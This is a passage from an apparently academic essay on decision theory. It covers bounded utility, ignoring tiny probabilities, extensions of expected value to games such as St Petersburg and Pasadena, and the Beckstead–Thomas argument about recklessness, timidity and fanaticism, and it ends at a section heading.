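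Bounds also make choices depend on how much value the world already contains. Suppose an agent uses the ratio function with k at a billion, and can either add a billion lives for sure or toss a fair coin for three billion. It prefers the sure billion if the world contains no other lives, but the toss if the world already contains 100 billion.

If a utility function has both an upper and a lower bound, adding a fixed amount to every outcome must sometimes change the ranking. Suppose it never did. Then an agent that was indifferent between staying put and a gamble that moves it one unit up or down would be indifferent to the same gamble from any starting point. Each one-unit step would therefore change utility by a fixed multiple of the change from the previous step. If that multiple is 1, utility is unbounded in both directions. If it is above 1, utility is unbounded above, and if it is below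 1, utility is unbounded below. The exponential function, which has stable rankings, is an example of the last case.

A floor on utility also leads to recklessness. If the world's total value is minus a billion, an agent with the ratio function should accept a coin toss that gains a billion on heads and loses any finite amount on tails. Its current utility is −1/2. Heads would raise its utility to 0 and tails would leave it above −1, so the average is always above −1/2. Accepting the toss violates second-order dominance whenever the possible loss is at least a billion.

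Moral uncertainty makes it harder still to rely on a bound. Baker considers agents who weigh moral theories by their probability and by how much is at stake under each. Total utilitarianism sets no limit on the stakes, so an agent who gives it any positive probability faces the problem of unbounded utility again, even if the theory they find most probable has a bound.

A bound on utility may be a claim that, beyond some point, further lives add less and less value. This would justify the agent's choices, but it conflicts with the view that each life counts equally. Russell and Isaacs warn against relying on intuition here, because people are bad at imagining large numbers. In one well-known experiment, people were willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than others were to save 2,000, though few would conclude that the other 18,000 birds are worthless.

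Alternatively, the bound may describe only an attitude to risk. The agent can then believe that a quadrillion lives are a thousand times as good as a trillion while refusing to risk the trillion to get the quadrillion. This attitude is coherent, and the countable principles give an agent some reason to adopt it. But they don't determine how cautious the agent should be, and an agent that picks k only to keep its expectations finite has no better reason to refuse a 99.8% chance of a quadrillion lives than to accept it.

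## The case for ignoring tiny probabilities or capping payoffs

Someone who would take that 99.8% chance of saving a quadrillion lives may still want to refuse a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving even more. *Truncation*, which alters a prospect before taking its expectation, separates the two cases. There are several versions:

- *Outcome discounting* ignores each outcome whose own probability is below a threshold ε, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
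- *Tail discounting* lines up the outcomes from worst to best, ignores the worst ε and the best ε of the probability, and rescales the rest.
- *Tail capping* keeps the probability of the extreme outcomes but treats their payoffs as no more extreme than those at the edge of the tail.
- A *fixed cap* treats every payoff above some amount M as M. A cruder variant discards payoffs above M altogether.

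### Why ignore a small chance

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St Petersburg game, also proposed solving it by outcome discounting, which means ignoring outcomes whose probabilities fall below some threshold. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes the thresholds that later writers chose. The naturalist Buffon picked 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that possibility. Condorcet picked 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Bradley Monton picked about 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks each person may choose their own threshold.

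Monton holds that rational agents must ignore such small probabilities. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 only that they may, partly because this gives the Pasadena game a definite value. If an agent ignores probabilities below one in a million, only the first 19 payoffs of the game count. A finite list has the same sum in any order, so the game is worth 0.72. The Altadena game is worth 1 more, as it should be.

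Other defences depend on what the agent knows. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances from low subjective probabilities, and suggests that an agent might have better reason to round the subjective ones down to zero. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, describes a related rule on which agents take everything they know as given and then maximize expected utility. This rule would let an agent dismiss a mugger they know is lying, but it is less clear that anyone knows a fair coin won't land tails 30 times in a row.

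### How much depends on the cut-off

The table gives the values of two infinite-mean prospects at two thresholds. The Pareto prospect has a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 0.5, so its chance of exceeding x is 1/√x.

| Version | St Petersburg, one in a million | St Petersburg, one in a billion | Pareto, one in a million | Pareto, one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome discounting | 19 | 29 | no answer | no answer |
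| Tail discounting | about 20 | about 30 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
| Tail capping | 21 | 31 | about 2 million | about 2 billion |

The value of the St Petersburg game changes slowly with the threshold, because each halving of the threshold adds only one toss. Under outcome discounting, the game is worth 13 at Buffon's threshold, 17 at Condorcet's and 50 at Monton's. Under tail discounting, the Pareto prospect is worth roughly one over the threshold, so an agent with a threshold of one in a million prefers a sure 10 million, while an agent with a threshold of one in a billion prefers the prospect. Outcome discounting can't assign the Pareto prospect a value, because every exact payoff in a continuous distribution has a probability of zero.

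A fixed cut-off on payoffs is no less arbitrary. If the agent discards payoffs above M, the mean of this Pareto prospect is √M − 1, which is 999 when M is a million and 999,999 when M is a trillion. If it counts them as M instead, the mean is 2√M − 1, about twice as much. Discarding also means, absurdly, that raising a prize from M to M + 1 makes it worthless. Capping avoids this, but an agent with a fixed cap and a similar floor has a bounded utility function that is flat at both ends. Such an agent faces all the problems of bounded utility and is also indifferent between M and 1,000M unless it adds a tie-breaker.

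Thresholds on probability make small differences in risk matter too much. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that tail discounting can rank a chance of creating one life above a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives when the first probability is just above the threshold and the second is just below it, however small the difference between them.

A threshold also doesn't stop an agent from giving up a sure good for a long shot. If the threshold is 0.00001, an agent with unbounded utility will give up any sure payoff for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize, because a one-in-a-million chance of the prize remains after the agent ignores the best outcomes with a total probability of 0.00001. Beckstead and Thomas find this no less objectionable than taking such a bet at a probability of 0.00001. A vague threshold might make the boundary less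 arbitrary, but the agent would still have to take long shots that are clearly above it.

### Why the simple version breaks dominance

Suppose an agent uses outcome discounting with a threshold of 0.001. A lottery has 2,000 different prizes, each worth more than 10 and with probability 0.0005. Every prize's probability is below the threshold, so the agent values the lottery at zero and takes a sure 1 instead, although the lottery is certain to pay more than ten times as much.

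Pruss (2022) gives a similar example, a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some large N. One could reply that the agent should ignore outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. Pruss objects that this doesn't specify which outcomes to ignore. If the agent starts with the best ones, it ignores a mugger's promises, and if it starts with the worst, it ignores disasters.

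Another reply is to group similar outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas ask whether ten years of happy life is one outcome or a vast number of slightly different ones. Kosonen considers treating outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other, but that doesn't help with 2,000 prizes of different sizes. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests pooling neighbouring payoffs until each group is probable enough to count. This handles the 2,000 prizes well, but it can bring back the St Petersburg paradox. The chance that the game lasts at least 20 tosses is 1 in 524,288, which is above a threshold of one in a million. An agent that pools all those prizes must count the group, and its average prize is infinite.

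Even when some outcomes are probable enough to count, outcome discounting can violate dominance. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, compare two playground paints, identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in a child with a rare condition. An agent that ignores the risk is indifferent between the paints, even if the safer one costs nothing extra. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that such an agent doesn't care if an ignored risk becomes much less likely or its outcome becomes much worse.

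The agent could use the ignored outcomes to break ties, which gives the right answer about the paint. But Kosonen shows that this isn't enough. With a threshold of 0.03, consider these two gambles:

| | $0 | $10 | $100 | Value after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 49% | 50% | 1% | $5.05 |
| Gamble B | 49% | 49% | 2% | $5.00 |

B dominates A because it replaces a 1% chance of $10 with a 1% chance of $100. However, the agent ignores the $100 prize in both gambles, so it treats B as A with a smaller chance of $10. It therefore strictly prefers A, and a tie-breaking rule would not change its choice.

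The agent could rule out dominated options before applying the threshold, but Kosonen finds this ad hoc. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this fix doesn't help when one option *almost* dominates another. If we change one of the 2,000 prizes to 0, the lottery no longer dominates a sure 1, and the agent still takes the sure 1.

The agent could instead ignore improbable *states*, so it leaves out the same possibilities for both options. In Kosonen's example, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100 and the agent ignores states with a probability below 2%.

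| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Prospect B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Prospect C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares A with B, the numbers 1 and 2 make the same difference, so they form a single state with a probability of 2%. The agent counts that state, and A beats B by $20 to $10. B beats C by $10 to $1 because the agent ignores the 1% chance of number 1. When the agent compares C with A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and it ignores both, so C beats A by $1 to $0. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

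Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any procedure for deciding which small-probability outcomes to ignore leads either to fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected utility or to cyclic preferences. Cibinel also applies the argument to tail discounting and to thresholds that vary with context.

### Whether cutting the tails repairs it

Tail discounting gives sensible answers in most of these cases. It ignores only the best two and worst two of the 2,000 prizes, so the lottery is still worth more than 10. Kosonen's gambles A and B tie at about $5.11, and the ignored outcomes break the tie in favour of B. A Cauchy prospect centred on zero is worth zero, because the agent cuts the same probability from each tail. Adding 1 to every payoff makes it worth 1.

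The rearrangement by percentiles explains why tail discounting respects dominance. If one prospect dominates another, its outcome is at least as good at every percentile. Tail discounting averages the outcomes between two fixed percentiles, so the dominating prospect's average can't be lower. Beckstead and Thomas note that the rule is an extreme form of Buchak's risk-weighted theory.

The tie-breaker can fail, though, when means are infinite. Suppose we add $1 to the St Petersburg prizes only when the game lasts more than 30 tosses. The new game dominates the old one, but at a threshold of one in a million they differ only in the part the agent ignores. The expected value of the ignored part is infinite for both games, so the tie remains. The agent can fix this by using dominance as the final tie-breaker.

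A harder question is whether to apply the threshold to the total value of the world or only to the difference the agent makes. Suppose the agent applies a threshold of one in a million to the total, and the value elsewhere follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of a billion lives. The agent can either save one life for sure or take a chance p of saving an astronomical number.

The agent ignores the astronomical prize, but the prize takes up part of the right tail that it ignores. This pushes some of the best background outcomes out of the tail, so the agent now counts them. Those outcomes are worth about 13 billion lives each, which makes the long shot worth about 13 billion lives times its probability p. A one-in-ten-billion chance is worth about 1.3 lives, so the agent must take it over saving one life, even though its threshold is one in a million. Dominance theory would require taking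 the long shot only if its probability were above about one in a billion.

If the agent applies the threshold to the difference its choice makes, it ignores the long shot but violates dominance again. Given the same background, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of the astronomical prize dominates saving one life for sure, yet the agent saves the one life. Kosonen points out that any version that ignores the background this way must sometimes violate dominance. So tail discounting can respect dominance or reliably ignore tiny probabilities, but not both. Either way, it also violates the sure-thing principle, which exposes the agent to money pumps.

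### Small risks that add up

Suppose a job has 2 million steps, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing someone. An agent who ignores probabilities below one in a million will ignore the risk at every step. By the end of the job, the chance that someone has died is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)^2,000,000, or about 63%. Tail discounting has the same result if the agent applies it to each step separately.

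Risks can add up across people too. Kosonen imagines someone who celebrates by firing a gun into the air in a crowded area. The falling bullet will probably hit somebody, but it is very unlikely to hit any particular person. Discounting therefore implies that the shot is good for each person in the crowd, because they all enjoy a few seconds of excitement.

In 2016, Yoaav Isaacs objected to discounting with a problem about choices over time. An agent who ignores the tiny risk in each of 2 million steps ends up ignoring a combined risk of 63%. As Kosonen reports, Smith and Monton replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The agent would then apply the discounting threshold to all 2 million steps at once and count the 63% risk.

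This gives the right answer about the job, but the agent has to decide which choices belong together. If it expects to take only one step, it ignores the risk. If it expects to take two, the combined risk is almost exactly one in a million, and whether it counts depends on the tenth decimal place or beyond. The number of people exposed also matters. Martin Peterson, a philosopher of risk, wrote that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson ask whether this would be true in a world of 10²⁰ people, where such a risk would kill about 100 million.

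They argue that the agent therefore has to consider the whole population over time. A regulator assessing a new chemical would need to know how many people it will ever affect and which other chemicals will follow it. Nobody can do this, and it removes one of the main practical reasons for ignoring small risks, which is to save effort. Terje Aven and a co-author, Seif, defend the threshold as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice", in a debate that continues in Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

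Evaluating choices together also brings back the tiny probabilities that discounting was supposed to exclude. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, an account of another part of Kosonen's work, estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of human extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. If a million donors gave $1,000 each, each donor's equal share of that reduction would be 1 in 100 billion. At most of the thresholds above, a donor who considers only their own gift would ignore that share, but one who considers all the gifts together would have to count the full 1 in 100,000.

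In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) tries to avoid these problems by replacing the probability threshold with one based on how *abnormal* an outcome would be. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A bus breakdown is abnormal in this sense, but an opponent's good poker hand isn't, however improbable.

Smith's example is a house with a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing each of two types of asbestos. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, the agent ignores each type separately but must count the 1 in 10,000 chance of asbestos of either type. A threshold based on abnormality avoids this problem, because finding either type would be exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal one. The agent therefore gets the same answer however it divides the risk.

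That answer may be wrong. If a death at any one step of the job would be abnormal enough to ignore, then so would a death at some step or other, which means the agent may ignore a 63% chance that someone dies. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, make a similar objection about diseases that are abnormal but common. They add that very high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, are both more abnormal and more dangerous than ordinary levels, so an agent following the rule may ignore the worst cases first. The playground paint also remains a problem if the child's condition is abnormal as well as rare. Smith replies to Lundgren and Stefánsson in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and outlines ways to modify the theory.

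## Extending expected value to gambles that lack one

Smith's rule, like every form of truncation, ignores some possible outcomes. The remaining approach is to count every payoff at its full size and probability, and look for comparisons that still make sense when expected values are infinite or undefined.

*Decision theory without finite standard expected value* (Vallentyne and Lauwers, 2014) shows what such a theory could add to dominance by comparing the St Petersburg game with a revised version that uses the same coin tosses.

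| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Original game | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Revised game | 1.8 | 5 | 9 | 17 | … |
| Difference | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

Both games have infinite expectations, and neither stochastically dominates the other, because the original is certain to pay at least 2 while the revised game is more likely to pay at least 5. Still, switching to the revised game is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 0.2, so an agent that values payoffs linearly should surely switch.

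### Comparing differences

Easwaran reaches this verdict from dominance and indifference to equal exchanges between equally likely sets of states. Because the first toss is equally likely to land heads or tails, we can take 0.6 from every payoff of the revised game that follows tails and add 0.6 to the payoff for heads. The result pays 2.4, 4.4, 8.4, 16.4 and so on, which is 0.4 more than the original game in every state.

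Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory (2008) gets the same figure directly. Instead of subtracting one expectation from another, it subtracts the payoffs in each state and takes the expectation of the difference:

½ × (−0.2) + ½ × 1 = 0.4.

This means that the revised game is exactly as good as the original with 0.4 added to every prize, not that one infinity is 0.4 larger than another. The theory also places the Altadena game 1 unit above the Pasadena game, provided the same tosses decide both.

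Colyvan's theory gives no answer if different coins decide the two games, because the differences in payoff then include both infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses. Altadena still stochastically dominates. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* gives an example of another gap. Suppose a friend will toss a coin with a two-thirds chance of tails if you bet 2 on tails, but a fair coin if you bet only 1. Ordinary expected utility favours the large bet, which has an expected gain of 2/3, over the small bet, which has an expected gain of zero. Colyvan's theory can't compare them, because it needs each state to have the same probability under both options.

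### Long-run averages

Colyvan's theory also doesn't determine whether the Pasadena game is better than nothing, since the difference between them is the Pasadena game itself, which has no expected value. Easwaran proposed in 2008 valuing such games by their long-run averages. A game has a *weak expectation* of v if, for any margin, the chance that the average of n independent plays is within that margin of v approaches 1 as n grows.

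Vallentyne and Lauwers give a test with two parts:

- The chance of a payoff larger than x in either direction, multiplied by x, must approach zero as x grows.
- If we replace payoffs larger than x with zero, the mean must approach v as x grows.

The Pasadena game passes the test because its payoff on toss n has size 2ⁿ/n and the chance of a larger one is 1/2ⁿ, so their product is 1/n, which falls to zero as n grows. The means of the cut-off games are 1, 1 − 1/2, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which approach ln 2, or about 0.69. An agent should therefore choose the game over a sure 0.5 but not over a sure 1. This partly answers the problem in Nover and Hájek's story about the shuffled cards, because shuffling doesn't change which payoffs are largest.

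The expectation is "weak" because a huge payoff will always eventually move the running average far from 0.69 again, even though the chance of its being far away at any particular late stage is tiny. A Cauchy prospect has no weak expectation because its tails are too heavy to pass the first part of the test, where the product approaches about 0.64 instead of zero.

Vallentyne and Lauwers combine the two ideas by taking the weak expectation of the difference between two options. An option that pays the St Petersburg prize plus the Pasadena payoff from the same tosses is worth 0.69 more than the St Petersburg game alone. They also allow a gamble's value to be a range. In one example, they choose the signs of the Pasadena payoffs so that the cut-off means keep moving back and forth between 0 and 1. They value that game at between 0 and 1, which is enough to rank it above any sure loss.

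It is less clear why someone who will play only once should care about the long run. Tarsney makes this objection to long-run arguments for expected value in general, and it seems at least as strong here. Someone who maximizes ordinary expected utility can appeal to axioms about single choices instead. The two authors disagree about how far to take weak expectations. Lauwers accepts them for one-stage lotteries but not for compound ones.

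### Lining up outcomes from worst to best

Meacham avoids the problem Colyvan's theory has with games that use different coins by ignoring which states the payoffs come from. Meacham's theory orders each option's outcomes from worst to best, subtracts one option's outcome from the other's at each percentile, and averages the differences. The same rearrangement turns stochastic dominance into a state-by-state comparison, so the theory always respects stochastic dominance. The Altadena game is 1 better than the Pasadena game at every percentile, even if the two games use different coins.

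If the gains and losses are still both infinite, Meacham ignores differences larger than n in either direction and looks at the average as n grows. One option is better if the average eventually stays above zero, even if it never settles on a number. The tails must also meet a condition that ensures adding a constant to every payoff can't upset the result. The Pasadena game meets this condition and again comes out 0.69 better than getting nothing.

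The theory has an odd consequence for an offer of double or nothing on the St Petersburg prize:

| Payoff | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … |
| Double or nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … |

The agent must refuse the double-or-nothing offer, because the original game is 1 better. But it would be indifferent to the offer if it knew which prize it had won. Meacham accepts this result, arguing that replacing an outcome with an even chance of double or nothing is harmless only if done finitely many times. Dominance alone forbids the offer, so this is a problem for anyone who accepts dominance and values finite payoffs linearly.

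### Shifting, scaling and negating values

Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, criticizes proposals like Colyvan's and Meacham's for being plausible without being fundamental. They give attractive answers, but one would expect those answers to follow from something simpler. Goodsell's alternative begins with a theory called DTU, after the paper "Decision theory unbound", which has four assumptions:

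- The agent can rank every pair of prospects, and its ranking is transitive.
- Mixing two prospects with a third, using the same probabilities, doesn't change which is better.
- The agent maximizes expected utility among prospects with finitely many outcomes, and there is an outcome at every level of utility.
- A dominating prospect is better.

Goodsell proves that these assumptions are consistent. They avoid Christiano's contradictions because the second allows only finite mixtures. They also imply that the St Petersburg game is better than any sure amount. If the game stops after k tosses and pays nothing when no heads has appeared, its expectation is k. The full game dominates this shortened version, so it is better than a sure k for every k.

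In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) adds principles on which the ranking of two prospects stays the same if we add the same amount to every payoff in both, or multiply every payoff by the same positive number, and reverses if we reverse the sign of every payoff.

These principles go beyond the familiar fact that utility has no natural zero or unit. The scaling principle concerns making every prize a hundred times larger, not measuring the same prizes in cents instead of dollars. Expected utility guarantees that this increase won't change the ranking when expectations are finite, but DTU doesn't guarantee it for other prospects.

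A symmetric prospect, such as a Cauchy prospect centred on zero, is therefore worth exactly 0. Reversing the sign of every payoff leaves the prospect unchanged. If it were better than 0, its reversal would be worse than 0, so the same prospect would be both better and worse than 0.

The *alternating St Petersburg game* is harder. It pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The terms of its expectation are therefore −1, 1, −1, 1, …, and their running total alternates between −1 and 0 instead of converging. Goodsell shows that the game is worth −1/2. It is equivalent to a fair toss between −2 and a copy of itself with every payoff multiplied by −2.

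1. Suppose the game is better than a sure −1/2.
2. Multiplying by −2 reverses the ranking, so the multiplied game is worse than a sure 1.
3. The original game is then worse than a fair toss between −2 and 1, which is worth −1/2.
4. This contradicts the supposition. Supposing that the game is worse than −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so the two must be equally good.

The same reasoning gives a value of 1/4 to Christiano's lottery over 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on. Goodsell's answer is halfway between 0 and 1/2, the values Christiano gets from two ways of pairing the payoffs.

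To value the Pasadena game, Goodsell also assumes continuity. Roughly, if each prospect in a sequence is at least as good as some alternative, and the expected difference between the sequence and a limiting prospect shrinks to zero, the limit is at least as good too. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Increase each loss in the game from 2ⁿ/n to 2ⁿ/(n − 1). The expected cost of these changes is (1 − 1/2) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …, which is ln 2. The new game is therefore worth ln 2 less than the Pasadena game.
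2. The new game pays 2, −4, 8/3, −16/3 and so on, so each loss is twice the gain before it and half as likely. It is therefore a 2/3 chance of a game Q, which contains only the gains, and a 1/3 chance of Q with every payoff multiplied by −2.
3. Goodsell uses the scaling principle to show that Q is as good as a fair toss between 0 and Q with its payoffs doubled.
4. Replacing Q in this way gives equal chances of 0, doubled Q and doubled Q with its signs reversed. That prospect is symmetric, so it is worth 0, and the Pasadena game is worth ln 2.

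If we add continuity, Colyvan's theory also follows from these principles. This is good evidence that the theory was on the right track, and it gives a reason, independent of repeated play, to value the Pasadena game at 0.69. We don't yet know whether all of Easwaran's weak expectations follow too.

Goodsell proves that the principles are consistent together by starting with an incomplete ranking and extending it until it covers every pair of prospects. At some steps, the next prospect could be ranked as good, bad or neutral without contradiction. The theory therefore requires an agent to rank some prospects but does not determine how.

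### Three lotteries that rule out a perfect theory

If value is simply the number of happy lives, no theory of this kind can satisfy both stochastic dominance and *separability*, the principle that adding the same unaffected prospect to two options never changes which is better. Russell (2021) shows this in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane first proved the underlying result, and Goodsell applied it to population ethics.

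W is a St Petersburg game with prizes in happy lives. X and Y use the same tosses as W, plus a bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X gives 1 life and Y gives one less than twice W's prize. If it lands tails, X and Y swap prizes.

| | Heads, toss 1 | Heads, toss 2 | Heads, toss 3 | … | Tails, toss 1 | Tails, toss 2 | Tails, toss 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
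| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | … | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 3 | 7 | 15 | … |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

Gambles X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. Gamble W has the same chances of 2, 4, 8, and so on, so it stochastically dominates both. Now suppose we add to the total the lives from a second lottery in a distant galaxy.

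1. W is better than X, so by separability W + W is better than X + W.
2. W is better than Y, so by separability X + W is better than X + Y.
3. W + W is therefore better than X + Y. But they give the same number of lives in every state.

Dominance theory avoids this because it doesn't imply separability. W dominates X, but W + W doesn't dominate X + W. W + W is certain to reach 4 lives but has only a 50% chance of reaching 5, while X + W has a 75% chance of reaching 4 and the same chance of reaching 5.

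Lauwers and Vallentyne's objection to dominance uses two linked games, which are X and Y with 1 added to every payoff. The average of the two games dominates both of them. Tarsney replied that averages can behave this way when expectations are infinite.

That reply is effective against an intuition about averages, but separability is harder to give up. Separability is the principle that we needn't know what is happening in a distant galaxy to decide what to do here. However, the distant lottery in Russell's example is connected to what happens here, since the same coins decide both, and an agent could reasonably care about that connection. The problem is worse for someone who thinks that value should be risk-neutral, because such connections don't affect the ranking when expectations are finite.

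### What each theory gives up

Colyvan's theory and that of Vallentyne and Lauwers compare payoffs state by state, so anything added to both options cancels out. Both theories therefore satisfy separability, but they violate stochastic dominance. For example, neither ranks W above X, because the expected gains and expected losses from choosing W over X are both infinite.

Vallentyne and Lauwers accept the consequence that two games can offer the same probabilities of the same payoffs without being equally good. For example, they consider two games incomparable if one pays 4, 8, 16 and so on when a bonus coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, while the other does the reverse. Russell finds this kind of view untenable. W is certain to give one more life than a version of X that uses W's tosses and no bonus coin. To deny that W is better than X, we would have to say that it matters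 morally which coins we toss.

Meacham and Goodsell keep dominance and give up separability. Meacham also leaves many prospects unranked, while Goodsell requires a complete ranking. The table shows which option, if any, each theory ranks highest.

| Comparison | Dominance alone | Colyvan | Vallentyne and Lauwers | Meacham | Goodsell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised or original St Petersburg, same coin | no ranking | revised | revised | revised | revised |
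| St Petersburg + 1 or St Petersburg, different coins | St Petersburg + 1 | no ranking | no ranking | St Petersburg + 1 | St Petersburg + 1 |
| Pasadena or a sure 0.5 | no ranking | no ranking | Pasadena | Pasadena | Pasadena |
| Alternating St Petersburg or a sure −1 | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking | alternating game |

Keeping both dominance and separability requires a different view of what is valuable. Russell describes a model that keeps both, in which each galaxy's value has a limit and the world's value is the sum across galaxies. Once a distant galaxy is close to its limit, no number of extra lives there can make up for a large loss nearby. The model avoids the contradiction by bounding utility, so it has all the drawbacks of a bound.

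One could also restrict separability. Russell notes that separability is consistent with dominance if every prospect involved has finitely many outcomes, or if the added prospect is a single certain outcome. But if distant events are irrelevant because our choice doesn't affect them, they should be irrelevant no matter how many possible outcomes they have. Russell leaves open whether there is a good reason to accept only the restricted principle.

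## Must tiny chances of vast value win?

All the extensions of expected value rank gambles with finitely many outcomes the same way expected value does, so they are just as fanatical. But rejecting fanaticism also has unwelcome consequences, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a series of trades.

You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers your chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

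Every swap looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking prospects must have at least one of these properties:

- **Recklessness.** For any finite payoff x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than x for sure.
- **Timidity.** However strictly we define a slight decrease in probability, there are a payoff x and a slight decrease from p to q such that a chance p of x is no worse than a chance q of any finite payoff.
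- **Non-transitivity.** Some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To see why, start with a guaranteed prize x. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight decrease in its probability. A finite number of such steps can bring the probability as close to zero as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

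Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. Wilkinson uses a similar series of trades to argue for fanaticism, but concedes that some people will find it easier to reject one of the trades.

### How many swaps each theory requires

Expected value is reckless, while bounded utility and tail discounting are timid. Dominance theory without background uncertainty is also timid, but only in a permissive sense. For example, neither a sure 1 year nor a 99.9% chance of 10 years dominates the other, so the agent may keep the sure year or swap it for the gamble.

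Background uncertainty makes some of the swaps compulsory. Suppose an agent cares about the total number of happy years lived, and F(x) is the chance that the background total is below x. The agent has a chance p of n years, and the devil offers to exchange it for a smaller chance p′ of a practically limitless prize.

The new prize lifts the total to x whenever the ticket wins and the background is below x, which has probability p′F(x). The old prize does so only if the background is also within n of x, which has probability p(F(x) − F(x − n)). The new ticket is therefore at least as likely to reach every level if, for every x,

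F(x − n)/F(x) ≥ (p − p′)/p.

For Laplace noise of scale b, the left side is smallest below the centre, where it equals e^(−n/b). Dominance theory therefore requires the swap only while

n ≤ b ln(p/(p − p′)).

Only the relative drop in probability matters. The limit is about 4.6b for a drop of 1% and 6.9b for the devil's drop of 0.1%, and it is almost the same when the new prize is only ten times larger. If b is a billion years, the agent must accept the first ten swaps, which leave it with a 99% chance of 10 billion years. After that it may stop or continue.

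Cauchy noise has heavier tails, so it raises the limit for a 0.1% drop to about 340 times the noise's scale. For any fixed background, however, F(x − n) shrinks to zero as n grows, so not every swap can be compulsory and dominance theory is timid.

The table compares the theories, with a scale of a billion years for the utility function and for both kinds of noise.

| Theory | Swaps required | Chance of winning after them | Next swap |
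|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | all 50,000 | below 1 in 10²¹ | none left |
| Tail discounting, threshold of one in a million | 13,808 | just over 1 in a million | forbidden |
| Exponential utility | 10 | 99.0% | forbidden |
| Dominance, no noise | 0 | 100% | permitted |
| Dominance, Laplace noise | 10 | 99.0% | permitted |
| Dominance, Cauchy noise | 12 | 98.8% | permitted |

The formula for Laplace noise also gives the limit for exponential utility, with k in place of b. If the devil offers all the tickets at once, dominance theory with Laplace noise rules out the first ten, including God's, and permits any of the others, even the last.

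The theory can still require an agent to take some very long shots. A chance of a vast prize dominates a single sure year if it is above about one in a billion. The ticket from the 20,000th swap has a 2 in a billion chance of winning, so the agent must prefer it to God's original ticket, which guarantees one year. The agent need not prefer it to a 99% chance of 10 billion years.

Wilkinson argues that if a theory rejects fanaticism, either its rankings can change when we multiply every payoff by the same positive number, or it must give enormous importance to tiny differences in probability. Exponential utility has the first problem. With k set to a billion years, an agent would trade a certain year for a 99.9% chance of 10 years, but wouldn't trade a certain 10 billion years for a 99.9% chance of 100 billion. Tail discounting has the second problem, because a tiny change in probability can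 move a prize across the threshold.

Wilkinson thinks that multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number shouldn't change how options rank, because value has no natural unit. Dominance theory with background uncertainty violates this principle too, but its violation is easier to defend. Its rankings depend on how large the payoffs are relative to the background, and they stay the same if we multiply the background by the same number.

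### Distant lives

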